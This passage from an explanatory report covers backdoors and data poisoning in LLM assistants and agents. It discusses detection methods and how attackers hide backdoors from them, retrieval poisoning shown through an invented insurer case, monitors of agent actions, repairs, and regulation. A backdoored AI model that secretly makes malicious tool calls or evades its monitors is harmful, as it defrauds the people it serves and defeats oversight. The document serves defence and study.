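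An attacker who knows the detection method can train a model to evade it. Petrowitsch and colleagues penalised their backdoored models for hinting at the planted behaviour on clean inputs. This hid the backdoor from methods that compare outputs or internal activity on ordinary text, but had little effect on the comparison of weights. Rearranging the model's internal units hid the backdoor from the weight comparison but had little effect on the other methods. Haselhorst and colleagues report that a similar penalty couldn't hide a backdoor from their own method without weakening the backdoor.

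Such disguises can make an attack less effective. When Hughes and colleagues forced poisoned models to match clean ones on ordinary inputs, the average success rate of backdoors that suppress refusals fell from about 39% to about 9%. Backdoors that changed the tone of answers still worked about 68% of the time, excluding one set of models that the training had ruined.

Pallakonda and colleagues had planted the hidden tool call themselves, so they knew what to look for when they tried to expose it by raising the temperature. This setting controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. At temperature T, a token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T). If the first token of a malicious call scores 10 points below the normal one, it is about 22,000 times less likely at a temperature of 1 but only about 150 times less likely at 2. At a temperature of 2, the poisoned agents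 made the malicious call on 2.1% to 4.1% of requests without the trigger, while clean versions never made it in 12,000 trials.

| Method | What the tester needs | Weights in the tested models | Result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner from Microsoft | The weights | 270 million to 14 billion | 36 of 41 poisoned models found | None on 13 clean models |
| Token search by Hughes and colleagues | The weights and the behaviour to look for | 1 to 70 billion | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 configurations | Many jailbreaks among the top candidates |
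| Weight comparison by Petrowitsch and colleagues | The weights before and after fine-tuning | 4 billion | A revealing word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings | It ranks words and gives no verdict |
| Activity comparison by Haselhorst and colleagues | The weights and a clean public model | Mostly about 7 billion | Trigger prompts diverged far more than near misses | It ranks prompts and gives no verdict |
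| High-temperature test by Pallakonda and colleagues | The weights and a way to recognise the malicious call | 4 and 8 billion | Malicious call on 2.1% to 4.1% of ordinary requests | None in 12,000 trials |

All five methods need the model's weights, so a company that rents a model over the internet can't use them as the researchers did. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that even people who download a public model can only send it inputs and read its outputs. People who download a model do have its weights, but few companies have staff who could analyse them.

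### Can an attacker hide a trigger for good?

Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker can't use the labels of poisoned examples alone to create a trigger rule so complicated that nobody could ever work it out.

Let V be the rule that determines which inputs trigger the backdoor. The attacker labels m examples according to V and trains the model on them. If the attack works, the trained model matches V with a small error rate of at most ε. A defender who has m labelled examples can repeat the training and get an equally good copy of V. An attacker therefore can't use examples to plant a rule that is too hard to reconstruct from them.

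Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights and found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction. But the defender needs labelled examples, which may not exist before an attack, so the method is most useful after an incident, when the company's logs may contain inputs that set the backdoor off. The proof does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly, and other researchers have built backdoors of that kind that resist reconstruction.

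### Watching documents, prompts and actions

Alerts on changed instructions are simple to build. The insurer can hash the live system prompt every few minutes and compare the result with the hash of the approved version. This will catch any change still present when the check runs, even a single comma. The safeguard can still fail if nobody reads the alert or if an intruder also replaces the approved hash. The approved hash should therefore be kept in a system that the prompt's editors can't change.

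Alerts on documents are less conclusive, because a busy company changes its documents every day. In tests, adding a reranker to the search nearly stopped planted instructions but did much less against plain disinformation. The insurer could also ask the assistant a fixed set of questions every night and report any change in the answers or the retrieved passages. The set would have to include a question about Harbour Garage to catch a notice about that garage.

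Monitoring an agent's actions has produced the strongest measured result. Pallakonda and colleagues screened 10,007 commands before they ran. A small classifier caught every malicious command but also flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones. When a language model then read the conversation behind each command the classifier had rated critical, false alarms fell to 1.73%, with an average delay of about half a second. An assistant that makes 2,000 legitimate calls a day would have about 35 false alarms a day at that rate.

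The malicious commands were all copies of one command, so the perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the monitor would catch other attacks. The monitor also looks for actions that the user's request doesn't justify. It would probably let through a payment to Harbour Garage, since the customer had asked for one.

Hu and colleagues likewise favour checking agents' actions over filtering training data, because a filter would have to catch nearly every planted document. They suggest running agents in isolation with few permissions and asking a person to confirm risky commands.

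A company that runs its own model can also monitor the model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites research in which simple detectors detected when a model was about to follow its backdoor. Given one input that triggered the backdoor and one that didn't, they ranked the triggering input as more suspicious more than 99% of the time. The researchers had built those models for the test, so the detectors may do less well on a model that a real attacker has poisoned.

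### What each repair leaves behind

| Repair | Rough time | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a document | Minutes | Copies elsewhere, and notes, decisions or training letters based on it |
| Clearing a memory | Minutes | The email or document that caused the note and can cause it again |
| Restoring a prompt | Minutes, if an old version exists | The intruder's login, and every answer given under the false prompt |
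| Replacing a package | Hours | Stolen passwords and anything the attacker installed with them |
| Retraining a model | Days to months | Planted examples that nobody identified, or a backdoor in the model it started from |

The insurer should remove a malicious email before clearing the assistant's memory, because otherwise the assistant may read the email again and save the same note. A company that replaces a bad package also has to change every password the package could have read. LiteLLM missed a similar step when it removed a leaked file but did not deactivate the master key in it.

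Retraining is so expensive that researchers have looked for ways to repair a poisoned model directly. Hughes and colleagues tried removing parts of the network. Removing half of the attention heads reduced the success rate of refusal backdoors from about 21% to about 10%, and removing half of the other main layers reduced it to about 7%. But the models kept only about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. With backdoors that changed the tone of answers, removing 90% destroyed the models' knowledge, while the backdoor's success rate rose from 46% to at least 61%.

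Ordinary safety training doesn't dependably remove backdoors, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that more specialised training has done better in some tests. If the insurer still has the version from before the poisoning, restoring it is safer than trying to repair the poisoned one.

### A planted policy notice

Suppose the garage's ally gets a notice into the insurer's index on 2 March. It states that Harbour Garage no longer needs inspections. On 14 May, 73 days later, an auditor comparing repairs with inspection reports notices the difference. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

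The insurer first stops automatic payments to the garage. Before deleting anything, it saves the notice, the index and the access logs, because they may be the only evidence of who added the notice. It then removes the notice, rebuilds the index and asks the assistant the customers' real questions again, because searching for the file's name could miss copies or a passage the attacker had disguised as a separate document. The provenance record shows which account added the notice, so the insurer checks everything else from that account and finds a second false document.

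Next, the insurer has to find the affected answers. Its log lists the passages the model received for each answer. The assistant gave 36,500 answers in those 73 days, and the model received the notice for 240 of them. The insurer reruns those 240 questions without the notice, several times each because the model's answers vary. The decision changes in 90 cases, 35 of which led to payments averaging $1,400, or $49,000 in total. A claims handler reviews all 240, since a rerun is only a guide to what the assistant would have decided. The insurer also offers to inspect the cars, because some of the repairs may be unsafe.

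If the log didn't list the retrieved passages, the insurer could identify them by repeating the search for each logged question. The assistant retrieves the three passages most similar to a question, so the model received the notice whenever it scored higher than the third-best genuine passage. To repeat the searches, the insurer needs the same encoder and the index as it was at the time. Without them, it would have to review every claim from the garage, which is possible only because the notice named a specific garage. If the insurer deletes its logs after 30 days, it can't check the first 43 days by repeating searches.

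The damage may extend beyond the 240 answers. The assistant may have saved "Harbour Garage needs no inspection" in its notes on a customer, and it would then repeat the claim in later conversations without retrieving the notice. The insurer should search those notes too. If it fine-tuned the model in April on recent letters, the model may also have learned the exemption from them. The insurer would then have to remove those letters and retrain from the version it had before March.

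### Is ordinary security enough?

Several security specialists regard the best-known incidents as ordinary security failures that happened to involve AI. If they are right, a company might need only good passwords, timely software updates and narrow permissions.

| Case | Would ordinary security have stopped it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey's Lilli | Yes | Every endpoint would have required a login |
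| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Yes | LiteLLM would have cancelled the leaked key |
| Fake Privacy Filter | Mostly | Staff would not have run a script from an unknown publisher |
| Drift | Partly | Narrower access would have limited what the thieves could copy |
| Binance | Probably | One stolen credential would not have been enough to deploy software |
| "Summarize with AI" buttons | No | The request reaches the assistant as the user's own |
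| False report of the president's death | No | Anyone may publish a web page |
| Backdoor from planted web text (experiment) | No | The company doesn't control the developer's training data |
| A garage's misleading claim letters (invented) | No | The insurer invites garages to write |

The specialists are right about the break-ins, which include the costliest incidents in the table. A company that still has unprotected endpoints should fix those before it buys a backdoor scanner. But access controls don't stop people who are allowed to write from adding false information. Against those attacks, a company needs provenance records, limits on what the assistant can do by itself, and logs that let it trace a false document to its effects. Real cases of this kind have mostly affected public assistants or individual users, while the backdoor that reached a finished agent from web text has so far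 been shown only in an experiment.

### What official guidance recommends

The May 2025 guidance is voluntary and applies to any organisation that uses AI in its operations. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, particularly encourages defence organisations to adopt it. Its advice on hashes, signatures and access is sound, but later evidence weakens the case for some of its other recommendations.

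If only a few examples are poisoned, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest adding clean data to outnumber them. But five months later, Souly and colleagues showed that using a hundred times as much clean fine-tuning data hardly changed the number of poisoned examples an attack needed.

The agencies also say a gradual decline in performance is more likely to come from data drift, while an abrupt change is more likely to come from an attack. A tailored attack may cause neither. If the insurer handles 2,000 claims a month and ten come from Harbour Garage, getting all ten wrong lowers overall accuracy by only half a percentage point.

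The agencies recommend trusting web data that appears on many different sites. That raises an attacker's costs, but perhaps not by much, since one Chinese provider published 13 posts about an invented research topic for $14. The agencies describe filtering malicious training data as "a best-effort endeavor".

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, legally requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and pretrained components. The article doesn't mention retrieval or memory poisoning, but its general resilience requirement seems broad enough to cover them.

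Companies don't have to comply with Article 15 yet. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for recruitment. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is 2 August 2028. The first group originally had until 2 August 2026, the date that Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* gives for compliance with the Act, and the second had until 2 August 2027. The law that postponed both deadlines came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the earlier of the original deadlines, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A text from the Council of the EU points to delays in preparing the technical standards that companies would use to comply.

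Article 15 may not cover the insurer's assistant even in 2027. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, lists systems that evaluate insurance prices among the high-risk uses. But the Act limits this category to risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and the assistant handles motor claims.

Other EU rules already apply. Since January 2025 the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required most insurers to manage risks from their computer systems and report major incidents, whether or not AI is involved. A loss of $49,000 might be too small to count as major. Since August 2025 the AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to protect them adequately against cyberattacks. If the developer of the insurer's model is one of them, it must already secure that model, though Article 15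 may never require the insurer to secure the assistant built on it.
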